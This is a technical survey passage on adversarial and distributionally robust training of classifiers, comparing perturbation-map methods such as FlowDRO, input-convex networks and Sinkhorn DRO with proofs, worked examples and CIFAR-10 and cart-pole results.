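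Stationary points lie within $L_0/(2\lambda)$ of the data point. On such a bounded set, an analytic objective takes only finitely many values at its stationary points. Neither reassignment nor ascent lowers an example's value, and an example keeps its own point in a tie. So in every round that changes something, at least one example moves to a higher value on its finite list. If example $i$ has $c_i$ such values, the method stops after at most $1 + \sum_i (c_i - 1)$ rounds.

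The final points are stationary and assignment-stationary, but they need not be the best, since every example may have missed the global maximum. With a finite number of gradient steps per round, the points generally keep changing slightly, so the user has to choose the number of rounds.

### What the large-batch guarantee is worth

A second theorem does guarantee a nearly optimal map for any penalty $\lambda > 0$. The data points must be independent draws from a distribution with finite variance and a density that is positive everywhere. The loss and its gradient must be Lipschitz, and the step size must again be below $2/(L + 2\lambda)$. Under these conditions, for any tolerance $\alpha > 0$, the probability that the search gap on the batch is at most $\alpha$ tends to 1 as the batch grows.

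The proof works by covering the input space with data. At the best destination of an example, the gradient of the penalised objective is zero, and the objective curves by at most $L + 2\lambda$ in any direction. Any point within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L + 2\lambda}}$$

of the best destination therefore has a value within $\alpha/2$ of the maximum. If the batch contains a data point that close, the first reassignment finds it or something better, and later operations cannot make things worse. In a large batch, few examples lack such a data point, and each of them adds at most $L_0^2/(4\lambda)$ to the total shortfall.

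This argument requires only that gradient ascent not make the result worse. The same guarantee would hold for a method that took no gradient steps and chose the best original data point for each example. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why combining reassignment with ascent should work well on a batch of moderate size.

In high dimension, the necessary batch is far too large. The proof needs data near every point within some distance $R$ of the origin, and $R$ grows as the tolerance shrinks. In $m$ dimensions, this region contains at least $(R/2r)^m$ separate balls of radius $r$, and the theorem's sufficient batch size is at least this number. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge this curse of dimensionality and put the growth at $\alpha^{-m/2}$ in the best case, which they say normally distributed data attain. This seems too optimistic to us, because $r$ is proportional to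 $\sqrt\alpha$ and $R$ to $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so the number of balls grows like $\alpha^{-m}$ for any data distribution.

A guarantee is useful only if its tolerance is below $L_0^2/(4\lambda)$, because leaving the data unchanged already has a search gap of at most that size. For any such tolerance, the definitions of $R$ and $r$ imply that $R/2r$ exceeds $2\sqrt2$. The theorem's guarantee then requires a batch of more than 8 examples in two dimensions, which is practical, but more than $10^{1387}$ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem gives only a sufficient batch size, so smaller batches might work, but it provides no reason to expect this. Images also violate its assumption about the density, because pixel values are bounded.

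High dimension limits the usefulness of reassignment in another way. If every two data points are at least as far apart as the sum of the distances they move, then by the triangle inequality no original point is closer to another point's destination than to its own, and the Monge gap is exactly zero. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 5.5 apart in Euclidean distance. An attack that moves each by at most 0.5 cannot bring one's destination closer to the other's original position than the other's own destination is. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report small positive Monge gaps of around 0.0008 for such attacks on CIFAR-10, which may therefore come from the smoothed estimate, from comparisons across labels or from nearly identical images.

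Jumping to another image's destination also incurs a large penalty. With $\lambda = 30$, the value used on CIFAR-10, the penalty for a jump of length 5.5 is about 920, far more than a classifier's usual cross-entropy loss on an image. Unless a batch contains very similar images, reassignment should rarely change anything, and better results from multi-start ascent would need another explanation, such as different step sizes or more gradient steps.

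Reassignment can make a much larger difference when the data points are close together relative to how far they are moved. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary varied the pole's mass and length. The adversary could perturb only these two numbers, and at $\lambda = 1$ the estimated Monge gap was 0.02 for gradient ascent and about 0.000001 for multi-start ascent.

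## Training a network to act as the perturbation map

Gradient ascent and multi-start ascent find destinations only for the data points in hand, so every new image needs a new search. We can instead train a neural network $T_\omega$, with parameters $\omega$, that takes a data point as input and returns the perturbed point. For a fixed model, the penalised problem then becomes

$$\max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(T_\omega(Z)) - \lambda \|T_\omega(Z) - Z\|^2\big].$$

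On the training set, no network can do better than the best destination for each point, so a network can improve on gradient ascent there only by coming closer to those destinations.

### One function for all data points

A trained network perturbs an unseen image in one pass. It can also turn new draws from $P$ into worst-case samples, as *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* points out. Xu and colleagues suggest training a second network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic data, and feeding its output to the perturbation map.

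The third reason is that the data points share parameters. Let $g_i = \nabla \ell(T_\omega(z_i)) - 2\lambda(T_\omega(z_i) - z_i)$, which is the direction in which gradient ascent would move the current destination of $z_i$. Let $J(z)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $T_\omega(z)$ with respect to $\omega$. After one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $B$ examples, the destination of any point $z$ moves by approximately

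$$\frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i=1}^B J(z)\, J(z_i)^\top g_i.$$

When a network acts as the perturbation map, every example in the batch affects the destinations of all points, including those outside the batch, whereas ordinary gradient ascent updates each $z_i$ using only $g_i$.

For the quadratic loss $z^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$, take the one-parameter map $T_a(z) = az$ and the training points 1 and 3. The objective is $5\big(a^2/2 - (a-1)^2\big)$, with derivative $5(2 - a)$. Gradient ascent from $a = 1$ with step size 0.1 gives 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. The resulting map $T(z) = 2z$ is optimal at every $z$, although training used only two points.

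A trained map can fail on points outside its training data. For the loss $|z|$ with $\lambda = 1$, the best map is $T(z) = z + \tfrac12\operatorname{sign}(z)$. An affine map $az + b$ trained on the points 1 and 3 learns $z + \tfrac12$, which is optimal at both. But it sends a new point at $-1$ to $-0.5$, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.5. Gradient ascent from $-1$ would have reached $-1.5$.

A learned map can have a search gap because the network cannot represent the best map, training misses the best parameters, or the map fits the training points but fails elsewhere.

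### FlowDRO

Xu and colleagues call their method FlowDRO. The network is a velocity field $f_\omega$, and the map follows it for one unit of time:

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds} = f_\omega(x_s, s), \qquad x_0 = z, \qquad T_\omega(z) = x_1.$$

This flow's velocity is learned freely in training, unlike that of the flows behind gradient attacks. Its paths never meet, so the map is invertible. It can bring two points arbitrarily close together but can't send them to the same place.

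One large flow would be hard to train, so they train several small ones in turn. The first block, $T_1$, maximises the penalised objective on the data. They then fix it, pass the data through it, and train $T_2$ on the result. After $k-1$ blocks the data have the distribution $P_{k-1}$, and block $k$ solves

$$\max_{T_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P_{k-1}}\big[\ell(T_k(Z)) - \lambda_k \|T_k(Z) - Z\|^2\big].$$

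The final map is the composition of all the blocks. Each block needs less memory than one large network would, and the user can stop after any of them.

The penalty in each block measures distance from the output of the previous block, as in the second attack of Zheng and colleagues. For the quadratic loss with $\lambda_k = 1$, every block doubles its input, so three blocks send $z$ to $8z$. The three penalties add up to $(1 + 4 + 16)z^2 = 21z^2$, whereas the penalty for a single move from $z$ to $8z$ would be $49z^2$. Moving $z$ to $8z$ is a very poor solution of the original problem with $\lambda = 1$, where the best destination is $2z$, but it gives the exact worst case for a $W_2$ ball of radius $7\sqrt m$, where $m = \mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]$. The penalties therefore set the size of the perturbation only indirectly, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Another problem in higher dimensions is that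 the composition need not be cyclically monotone, even if every block is.

Xu and colleagues prove that a locally optimal distribution with a density is globally optimal if $\lambda > L/2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. Plain gradient ascent already finds the best destinations under the same condition. Their results do not guarantee that training brings the network's parameters to a stationary point or a global optimum.

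In their main experiment on images, they trained a VGG-16 network, a convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it. A variational autoencoder (a pair of networks that compress images and reconstruct them) encoded each image as 192 numbers, which three blocks with $\lambda_k = 0.05$ then perturbed. For a fair comparison, they made every attack change the images by the same mean squared Euclidean distance.

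| | No attack | FlowDRO | Projected gradient, Euclidean | Projected gradient, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.02% | 24.22% | 61.44% | 41.57% |
| Average loss | 2.03 | 32.32 | 6.22 | 10.51 |

FlowDRO was by far the strongest attack, but we can't tell from the table how much of this comes from the network. FlowDRO may move some images further than others, and Le and colleagues found that sharing a budget across images in this way can by itself lower a classifier's accuracy by tens of percentage points. The Euclidean baseline also looks weak. An attack that limits the largest change usually pushes most pixels to their limit, so its perturbations have similar Euclidean lengths for all images. A good Euclidean attack should then do about as well or better, yet this one left accuracy 20 points higher. Gradient ascent with a shared budget would have been a more informative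 baseline.

Xu and colleagues also used the flow for training, alternating several updates of the map with one update of the classifier. They compared the result with Sinha and colleagues' gradient ascent on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The flow gave clearly lower error under strong attacks, and usually slightly lower error when the attack changed an image by less than 20% of its norm.

Perturbations this large can make an image's original label doubtful. On MNIST, the flow turns some zeros into what look like eights. Xu and colleagues regard such changes as meaningful, and they are for the privacy application, where the aim is to hide the original digit. They are harder to interpret as a test of a classifier, because the cost function does not allow the label to change. The image still counts as a zero, although classifying it as an eight is arguably not an error.

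### Fitting a network to moving points

Cheng and colleagues separate the search for destinations from the training of the network. They store a perturbed point $v_i$ for every training point $z_i$, starting from $v_i = z_i$. Each iteration takes one gradient step for the perturbed points in a batch and one for the model:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta\big(\nabla_z \ell(\theta, v_i) - 2\lambda(v_i - z_i)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{B}\sum_{i=1}^B \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, v_i).$$

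This is gradient descent-ascent. Sinha and colleagues restart the ascent from the data for every model update, but here the perturbed points keep their positions while the model changes. Meanwhile, a network learns to reproduce their positions by minimising the matching loss

$$\frac1B \sum_{i=1}^B \|T_\omega(z_i) - v_i\|^2.$$

The search does not use the network. If the perturbed points are stationary points of the penalised objective, replacing them with the network's outputs lowers the objective's average value by at most $\tfrac12(L + 2\lambda)$ times the matching loss, because the objective's curvature is at most $L + 2\lambda$.

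The network may be unable to achieve a small matching loss when neighbouring points move in opposite directions. With the loss $|z|$ and $\lambda = 1$, gradient ascent moves a point at $-0.1$ to $-0.6$ and a point at $0.1$ to $0.6$. If the network is too smooth to separate the two points, it must send both to the same destination. The matching loss is then smallest at 0, halfway between $-0.6$ and $0.6$, but $|z|$ is also lowest there. Training the network directly on the penalised objective would send both points to $0.5$ or both to $-0.5$. The average penalised value is $0.35$ for the separate destinations, $0.24$ for the best common destination and $-0.01$ for 0.

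Cheng and colleagues prove that descent-ascent reaches a point where both gradients are of order $\varepsilon$ (here a tolerance, not a radius) in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance thus takes about four times as many steps. The proof assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient and that, at every data point, the penalised objective $\phi$ has a unique maximiser and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

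$$\tfrac12\|\nabla \phi(v)\|^2 \ge \mu\big(\max \phi - \phi(v)\big) \quad \text{for some } \mu > 0.$$

Under this condition, the gradient can vanish only at the global maximum. The theorem nominally covers any penalty, but a weak penalty usually leaves several local maxima, which violate the condition. For example, the rippled loss $3z + \sin(10z)$ violates it at $\lambda = 1$.

A second theorem, for the problem with the order of maximisation and minimisation reversed, replaces this condition with the requirement that the average loss on the perturbed data stay strongly convex in the model's parameters throughout the run. It guarantees only a stationary point. Both theorems concern an unrestricted map on the population, so they cover neither the network nor the effect of a finite sample.

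In a regression problem with 200 points in the plane and $\lambda = 1$, descent-ascent used 751 rounds of gradient evaluations for the perturbed points, while a method that solved the inner maximisation at every model update used 1,078. Both reached the same solution. For images, Cheng and colleagues worked with autoencoder codes, using 1,000 training images from MNIST and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. The gradients and the matching loss shrank together, so the network could learn while the points were still moving. On test images, the map's output looked similar to the path of the nearest training image. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the map raises the loss on new images.

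### Gradients of convex functions

The flow and the matched network can both learn maps that move data farther than needed to produce the same distribution. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prevent this by designing the network to compute a single number $\psi_\omega(z)$, convex in $z$, and using its gradient as the map, $T_\omega = \nabla \psi_\omega$.

Every such map is cyclically monotone. By convexity, for any data points and any permutation $\sigma$,

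$$\psi_\omega(z_{\sigma(i)}) \ge \psi_\omega(z_i) + \langle T_\omega(z_i),\, z_{\sigma(i)} - z_i \rangle.$$

When we sum over $i$, the values of $\psi_\omega$ cancel and leave $\sum_i \langle T_\omega(z_i), z_{\sigma(i)} - z_i\rangle \le 0$, which is the definition of cyclical monotonicity with the squares expanded.

The restriction doesn't exclude the best map when all the data have the same label. Let $\phi_\lambda(z)$ be the largest penalised value for a data point at $z$. Expanding the square gives

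$$\phi_\lambda(z) + \lambda\|z\|^2 = \max_{z'} \big\{ \ell(z') - \lambda\|z'\|^2 + 2\lambda\langle z', z\rangle \big\}.$$

For each $z'$, the expression in braces is linear in $z$, so the right side is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Where the best destination is unique, the gradient of the right side is $2\lambda$ times that destination. The best map is therefore the gradient of the convex function $(\phi_\lambda(z) + \lambda\|z\|^2)/(2\lambda)$, whatever the shape of the loss. In the quadratic example, this function is $z^2$ and its gradient is $2z$.

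An input-convex neural network keeps $\psi_\omega$ convex for all parameter values. With $K$ hidden layers, it computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= s(W_0 z + b_0), \qquad y_{k+1} = s\big(e^{V_k} y_k + W_k z + b_k\big),\\
\psi_\omega(z) &= (e^{v})^\top y_K + \tfrac12 z^\top (D^2 + A^\top A) z + w^\top z + b,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $D$ is diagonal, the exponentials apply to each entry, and $s$ is a smooth, convex, increasing activation. Positive weights between layers preserve convexity, and the direct connections from $z$ may have any sign because they are linear. The quadratic term contributes a linear map to the gradient, which lets training start near the identity.

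Each round takes $K'$ gradient steps on $\omega$ to raise the average penalised value on a batch, then one step on the classifier using the perturbed batch. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues guarantee only that the map is cyclically monotone, a property that even the identity map has. They don't prove that this procedure finds the global optimum or even a stationary point. Large enough input-convex networks can approximate any Lipschitz convex function on a compact set, but training can still produce a poor map.

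When there are several classes and the map does not use the label, the restriction can exclude the best map, because a single convex function rules out crossings between classes and the best map sometimes needs them. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the map depend on the class. The map for CIFAR-10 appears to use the image without its label, since the reported number of parameters grows by exactly 3,072, the number of pixel values, for each extra row of $A$. The restriction probably matters little there, because small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images rarely cross.

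Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained an input-convex map together with a ResNet-18, then tested the map on unseen images and unseen classifiers. Perturbing 9,085 test images lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.38% to 74.29%. The same perturbed images lowered the accuracy of four other ResNet-18 models by 39 to 56 percentage points, and that of four vision transformers, which have a different architecture, by 25 to 40. The first ResNet-18 presumably lost less because it had trained against this map. The map clearly generalised beyond the images and classifier it was trained with, but the experiment included no other attack of the same size for comparison.

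### Seven training methods on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also compared seven ways of computing perturbations during training. Each run started from a ResNet-18 trained on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, and continued for another 50 with perturbed images. The penalised methods used $\lambda = 30$, while standard adversarial training and the test attacks both used a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The unconstrained network had the same depth and width as the input-convex one, but trained directly on the penalised objective instead of matching moved points. Sinkhorn DRO and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO are entropic methods, which use random perturbations.

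| Method | Unperturbed | AutoAttack | Monge gap ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 90.05% | 50.26% | 8.06 | 659 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 90.08% | 48.86% | 8.01 | 1,320 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 4.71 | 3,612 |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 32.5 | 11,051 |
| Input-convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 0.001 | 4,037 |
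| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 49.61% | 13.7 | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 91.03% | 50.37% | 56.3 | 6,396 |

The input-convex network did best on both accuracy measures, and the unconstrained network did worst. Weak test attacks don't seem to explain the result. The input-convex network had 58.11% accuracy under projected gradient descent, only 0.4 points more than under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. The difference was 6 points for the unconstrained network.

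Among the methods that perturb the data, the two with the smallest Monge gaps (the amount by which reassigning the perturbed points could reduce the average squared distance moved) were the most robust. Otherwise, a smaller gap did not consistently go with greater robustness. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO had the largest gap but the third-highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary training, which leaves the data unperturbed, had a gap of zero and almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. In a separate experiment with a linear classifier on image features, the unconstrained network was nearly as accurate under attack as the input-convex one, although its Monge gap was larger than that of gradient ascent.

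The gaps also seem too small to explain the 9-point difference in accuracy between gradient ascent and the input-convex network. At $\lambda = 30$, a Monge gap of 0.0008 implies a search gap of at least 0.024 in cross-entropy loss.

Variations in the network's design suggest that capacity matters instead. All input-convex maps are cyclically monotone, but their results differed widely. With four hidden layers of 64 units, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 47.56% when the matrix $A$ had 16 rows, 55.21% with 128 and 58.11% with 512. The unconstrained network reached 50.34%, which is better than the version with 16 rows. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that the number of rows matters more than depth or width. That holds for their smaller networks, but in a network with six layers of up to 1,024 units, increasing the rows from 8 to 512 raised accuracy only from 57.28% to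 58.46%.

A map learned under one penalty can also be reused as the starting point for the next. Lowering $\lambda$ from 60 to 30 in five stages without resetting the network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.71% to 58.92%. Keeping $\lambda$ at 30 and taking 50 steps per batch instead of 20 gave 58.81%.

The methods in the table used different amounts of computation. Training with the input-convex map took six times as long as standard adversarial training, and nobody tested standard adversarial training with that much time. Multi-start ascent took 30 gradient steps per batch, against 20 for ordinary gradient ascent, and used its own step sizes. The paper calls the input-convex map faster than every other DRO baseline, but gradient ascent with a penalty took a third as long. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the runtimes are totals or times per epoch, so we rely only on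 their ratios.

More importantly, AutoAttack limits each image separately, so the table doesn't measure DRO risk. Standard adversarial training targets the same quantity that AutoAttack tests, at the same radius, yet it scored 7 points lower than the input-convex map. It is therefore hard to attribute the map's advantage to solving the DRO problem better. An attack with a budget shared across images, like those of Bai and colleagues or Le and colleagues, would test DRO risk more directly. To compare the maps, one could freeze a single classifier and measure the penalised value that each map achieves on the same images. The map with the highest value would have the smallest search gap.

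The results on natural shifts are mixed. The input-convex model classified 82.56% of CIFAR-10.1 and 80.12% of CIFAR-10.2 correctly, more than any other robust model but 3 to 5 percentage points less than the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images, average accuracy was 81.92% for the ordinary model, 82.77% for the input-convex model and 83.23% for multi-start ascent. The robust models had a clearer advantage at the highest severity, where the input-convex model scored 73.95% and the ordinary model 68.41%.

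The differences were larger in the cart-pole problem, where the adversary changes only two numbers. With $\lambda = 1$ and a maximum of 1,000 steps, controllers kept the pole balanced for the following average times in the original environment and with a pole heavier than any used in training.

| Training method | Original | Heavier pole |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 186 | 179 |
| Unconstrained network | 228 | 215 |
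| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 342 | 279 |
| Multi-start ascent | 570 | 426 |
| Input-convex network | 829 | 725 |

The unconstrained network again did worse than gradient ascent, although its estimated Monge gap was ten times smaller. To keep the pole's mass and length within bounds, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues apply a sigmoid to each output of the input-convex map and the inverse sigmoid to each input. The combined map is generally not the gradient of a convex function, so its construction doesn't guarantee cyclical monotonicity here, but its estimated Monge gap was below $10^{-7}$.

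## Random perturbations instead of a single map

Most of the methods so far send each data point to one destination. A method can instead assign each data point $z$ a probability distribution $\gamma_z$ over destinations and draw a new destination each time the point comes up in training. Every coupling has this form, so random perturbations can reach every distribution in the Wasserstein ball and leave no splitting gap. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that optimising over couplings also makes the budget constraint linear. Most methods that use random perturbations choose $\gamma_z$ by adding an entropy term to the objective. This gives an explicit formula for the worst-case distribution, but that distribution has a lower expected loss than the worst case without the entropy term, and it can be very hard to sample from.

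### Random starts

Projected gradient descent often starts from a uniformly random point $u$ within the allowed radius, so each data point $z$ already has a distribution of perturbed points $T_K(z, u)$.

For the earlier loss $x^2 + x^3/2 - x/10$, with a data point at 0 and $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack that starts at 0 ends at $-1$, where the loss is 0.6, although the loss at 1 is 1.4. The slope is positive at starting points above 0.048, so with enough small steps a random start leads to 1 with probability 0.476 and to $-1$ otherwise, which gives an average loss of 0.98. An attack that keeps the best of five random starts fails to reach the higher maximum 4% of the time.

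If we treat the random seed $u$ as part of the input, $T_K$ is again an ordinary map, sending each pair $(z, u)$ to one point. The perturbed data then follow the pushforward of the joint distribution of $z$ and $u$ under $T_K$. Any random perturbation in Euclidean space can be written this way.

The seed also lets a map split the mass at a data point. Suppose the data points are at 0 and 10, the model makes errors between 2 and 8, and the $W_2$ radius is 1. No map of the data alone can cause any errors within this radius. A map with a seed $u$ uniform on $[0,1]$ can send 0 to 2 when $u < 1/2$ and leave it in place otherwise. The average squared move is 1 and the expected loss is 1/4, which equals the DRO risk. Replacing each data point with $K$ copies, as in the earlier construction, is equivalent to using a seed with $K$ possible values.

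### Adding entropy

For a fixed model, using random perturbations, like dividing a point's mass, cannot raise the pointwise adversarial risk or the penalised risk. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) notes that the best distribution therefore collapses to a single point. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out distributions, and trained classifiers against the resulting distributions.

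In the simplest version, the perturbation of an image is $\varepsilon \tanh(\mu + \sigma r)$, where $r$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\tanh$ applies to each pixel separately. Gradient ascent adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each image. With $k$ noise samples per step, training takes about $k$ times as long as with projected gradient descent. To shorten training, a second version trains a network to predict $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the image. A third trains a network to turn the image and a noise vector directly into a perturbation, which allows more complicated distributions.

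On 100 test images, the average distance between two adversarial examples for the same image was 1.95 for the simplest version and 1.56 for projected gradient descent with random restarts. The two attacks were about equally strong, so the extra diversity did not come from weaker perturbations.

Later methods do not restrict $\gamma_z$ to a family of this kind, and the best distribution then has a closed form. Let $h(z')$ be the value of destination $z'$ for one data point, either the loss itself or the loss minus a penalty for distance. Let $\nu$ be a reference distribution over the allowed destinations, such as the uniform distribution on a ball. The entropic problem is

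$$\max_{\gamma} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[h(Z')] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma \,\|\, \nu) \big\},$$

where the temperature $\tau > 0$ sets the charge for concentrating on a few destinations. Let $\gamma^*$ be the distribution whose density with respect to $\nu$ is proportional to $e^{h(z')/\tau}$. Substituting this density into the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives, for every $\gamma$,

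$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[h(Z')] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma \,\|\, \nu) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{h(Z')/\tau}\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma \,\|\, \gamma^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\gamma$, and the second is never positive. The maximum is therefore $\tau \log \mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{h/\tau}]$, and only $\gamma^*$ attains it. This log-average-exponential is a smooth version of the maximum of $h$. It approaches that maximum as the temperature $\tau$ falls to zero, and approaches the average of $h$ under $\nu$ as $\tau$ grows.

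In the quadratic example, the loss is $z^2/2$, the penalty is $(z'-z)^2$ and the reference is the uniform measure on the whole line. The worst case for a data point $z$ is then a Gaussian distribution with mean $2z$ and variance $\tau$, so the random perturbation applies the best map, $z \mapsto 2z$, and adds noise.

### A loss with two equal peaks

Suppose a data point lies at 0 and perturbed inputs must lie between $-1$ and 1. The loss is 1 within 0.05 of $-0.5$ or $0.5$, and 0 elsewhere. A map can send the point to only one of these two peaks, but either peak attains the largest loss, so the map's search gap is zero. The entropic version puts equal mass on both peaks and some mass elsewhere. The loss is 1 on a tenth of the allowed interval, so with a uniform reference the smoothed value is $\tau \log(0.9 + 0.1\, e^{1/\tau})$.

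| Temperature $\tau$ | Mass on each peak | Expected loss | Smoothed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.232 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.451 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 0.471 | 0.943 | 0.551 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.770 |

At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the probability mass is on the peaks, and the smoothed value is below 1 almost entirely because of the penalty for concentrating the mass there.

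The choice between peaks matters once the model changes. Suppose the heights are $1 + \theta$ and $1 - \theta$ for a model parameter $\theta$. The largest loss is $1 + |\theta|$, whose slope jumps from $-1$ to 1 at $\theta = 0$. Training on the higher peak alone with a fixed step size moves $\theta$ back and forth across zero. At low temperature, the slope of the smoothed value is approximately $\tanh(\theta/\tau)$, which passes continuously through zero, so $\theta$ settles at zero if the steps are small enough.

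### Where the entropy enters

The regularised $W_\infty$ formulation and the smoothing method of Piat and colleagues both let each data point move by at most $\varepsilon$. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) starts from DRO with a $W_\infty$ ball and subtracts a divergence between the transport plan and one that spreads each point's mass uniformly over the $\varepsilon$-ball around it. Piat and colleagues replace the DRO problem with the pointwise one, then smooth the maximum for each data point. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a uniform reference, the two objectives are identical.

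Wang and colleagues' formulation also allows other divergences. With a quadratic divergence, the density is proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold, and is zero below it. In the two-peak example, the quadratic version puts all the mass on the peaks when the regularisation weight is at most 0.1, while the entropic version always leaves some mass elsewhere.

Sinkhorn DRO, by contrast, puts the entropy inside the distance. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the distance as

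$$S_\kappa(P, Q) = \inf_\gamma \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(Z, Z')] + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma \,\|\, P \otimes \nu) \big\},$$

where $c$ is a transport cost such as squared distance, $\kappa$ is the weight on entropy, and $P \otimes \nu$ draws the origin and the destination independently. The largest expected loss within Sinkhorn distance $\rho$ of the data is then

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[ \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Z' \sim \nu}\, e^{(\ell(Z') - \lambda c(Z', Z))/\tau} \Big] \Big\}, \qquad \tau = \lambda\kappa.$$

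This is the duality formula for a Wasserstein ball, but with a smoothed inner maximum. All data points share one multiplier $\lambda$, so budget left unused at one point can still be used at another. If the cost is squared distance and $\nu$ is the uniform measure on the whole space, the smallest non-empty ball contains only one distribution, that of the data plus Gaussian noise.

The worst-case distribution has a density whenever $\nu$ does, even when the data are a finite sample. Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic than a worst case with at most $n + 1$ locations. That is reasonable for a continuous quantity such as product demand, but it's less clear that adding noise to every pixel makes a distribution of images more realistic. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, note that the reference can also include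 prior knowledge when there are few samples. They prove that Sinkhorn balls are convex and weakly compact under standard assumptions, and use this to reduce a robust linear control problem to convex programming.

### Estimating the smoothed maximum

The three methods replace a search for the best destination with an average over random ones.

| | Sinkhorn DRO | Regularised $W_\infty$ | Smoothing of Piat and colleagues |
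|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy applies to | Transport plan, inside the distance | Transport plan, in the objective | Perturbation of each point |
| Samples | Gaussian around each point | Uniform in each ball | Uniform in each ball |
| Limit at zero temperature | DRO risk for the chosen cost | Pointwise adversarial risk | Pointwise adversarial risk |
| Error from temperature | Vanishes, no rate | Vanishes, no rate | About $m\tau\log(1/\tau)$ for a Lipschitz loss in $m$ dimensions |
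| Error from $N$ samples | Bias of order $1/N$ | Bias of order $1/N$ | At most $\tau e^{\Delta/\tau}/\sqrt N$ on average |
| Proved convergence | Near-optimal for convex losses | Near-optimal for convex losses, near-stationary for smooth ones | Critical points, no rate |

Here $\Delta$ is the range of the loss, and "convex" means convex in the model's parameters. The Gaussian sampling assumes a squared-distance cost. Piat and colleagues' temperature bound also applies to the entropic form of the regularised $W_\infty$ method, because the smoothed objective is the same.

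The bias arises because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. In the two-peak example at $\tau = 0.1$, ten uniform samples all miss the peaks 35% of the time, and the average estimate is 0.52 instead of 0.77.

Both papers by Wang, Gao and Xie reduce this bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. The algorithm draws a random level $l$ from 0 to $L$, with probability proportional to $2^{-l}$. If $l$ is above 0, it takes $2^l$ samples, computes the gradient estimate from all of them, and subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves. It then divides this difference by the probability of drawing that level. On average, the result equals the estimate from $2^L$ samples. With $L = 10$, the bias is the same as with 1,024 samples, but the method uses only 5.5 samples on average.

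Wang and colleagues prove that Sinkhorn DRO with a fixed multiplier needs about $1/\delta^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\delta$ of the optimum when the loss is bounded, Lipschitz and convex in the parameters. The regularised $W_\infty$ method has a similar guarantee under further conditions. They also prove that the entropic version reaches a nearly stationary point with about $1/\delta^4$ samples for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters. Both rates hold at a fixed temperature.

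Piat and colleagues use the same large set of $N$ random perturbations for every data point and update. The gradient for each example is a weighted average over the perturbations, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. With $\tau$ and $N$ fixed, training converges to critical points of the sampled objective. A second version converges to critical points of the pointwise adversarial risk if $\tau$ falls slowly enough as $N$ grows and the parameters stay in a bounded set. Neither result requires the loss to be concave in the input, but the loss must be differentiable in the parameters. "Critical point" is defined broadly here, so the guarantee doesn't rule out poor solutions.

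Halving the combined error bound requires roughly squaring the number of samples, because $\tau$ can fall only like $1/\log N$ if $e^{\Delta/\tau}/\sqrt N$ is to stay small. Piat and colleagues reject the simpler method of taking the largest loss among $N$ random points because its error is of order $N^{-1/m}$. But for any fixed dimension $m$, $N^{-1/m}$ eventually falls below $1/\log N$. The case for smoothing therefore seems to us to rest on its gradients, not on a better estimate of the maximum.

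The experiment also comes close to the simpler method. It used 500,000 samples and $\tau = 10^{-4}$, so a perturbation with a loss 0.001 below the highest received a relative weight of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The task was to use eight layout features to identify which of 12 scribes had copied a page of a medieval Bible. Accuracy was similar to that of training with projected gradient descent, slightly better on unperturbed data at moderate radii and slightly worse under attack. At a radius of 0.3, training took 11 hours, compared with 47 minutes for projected gradient descent.

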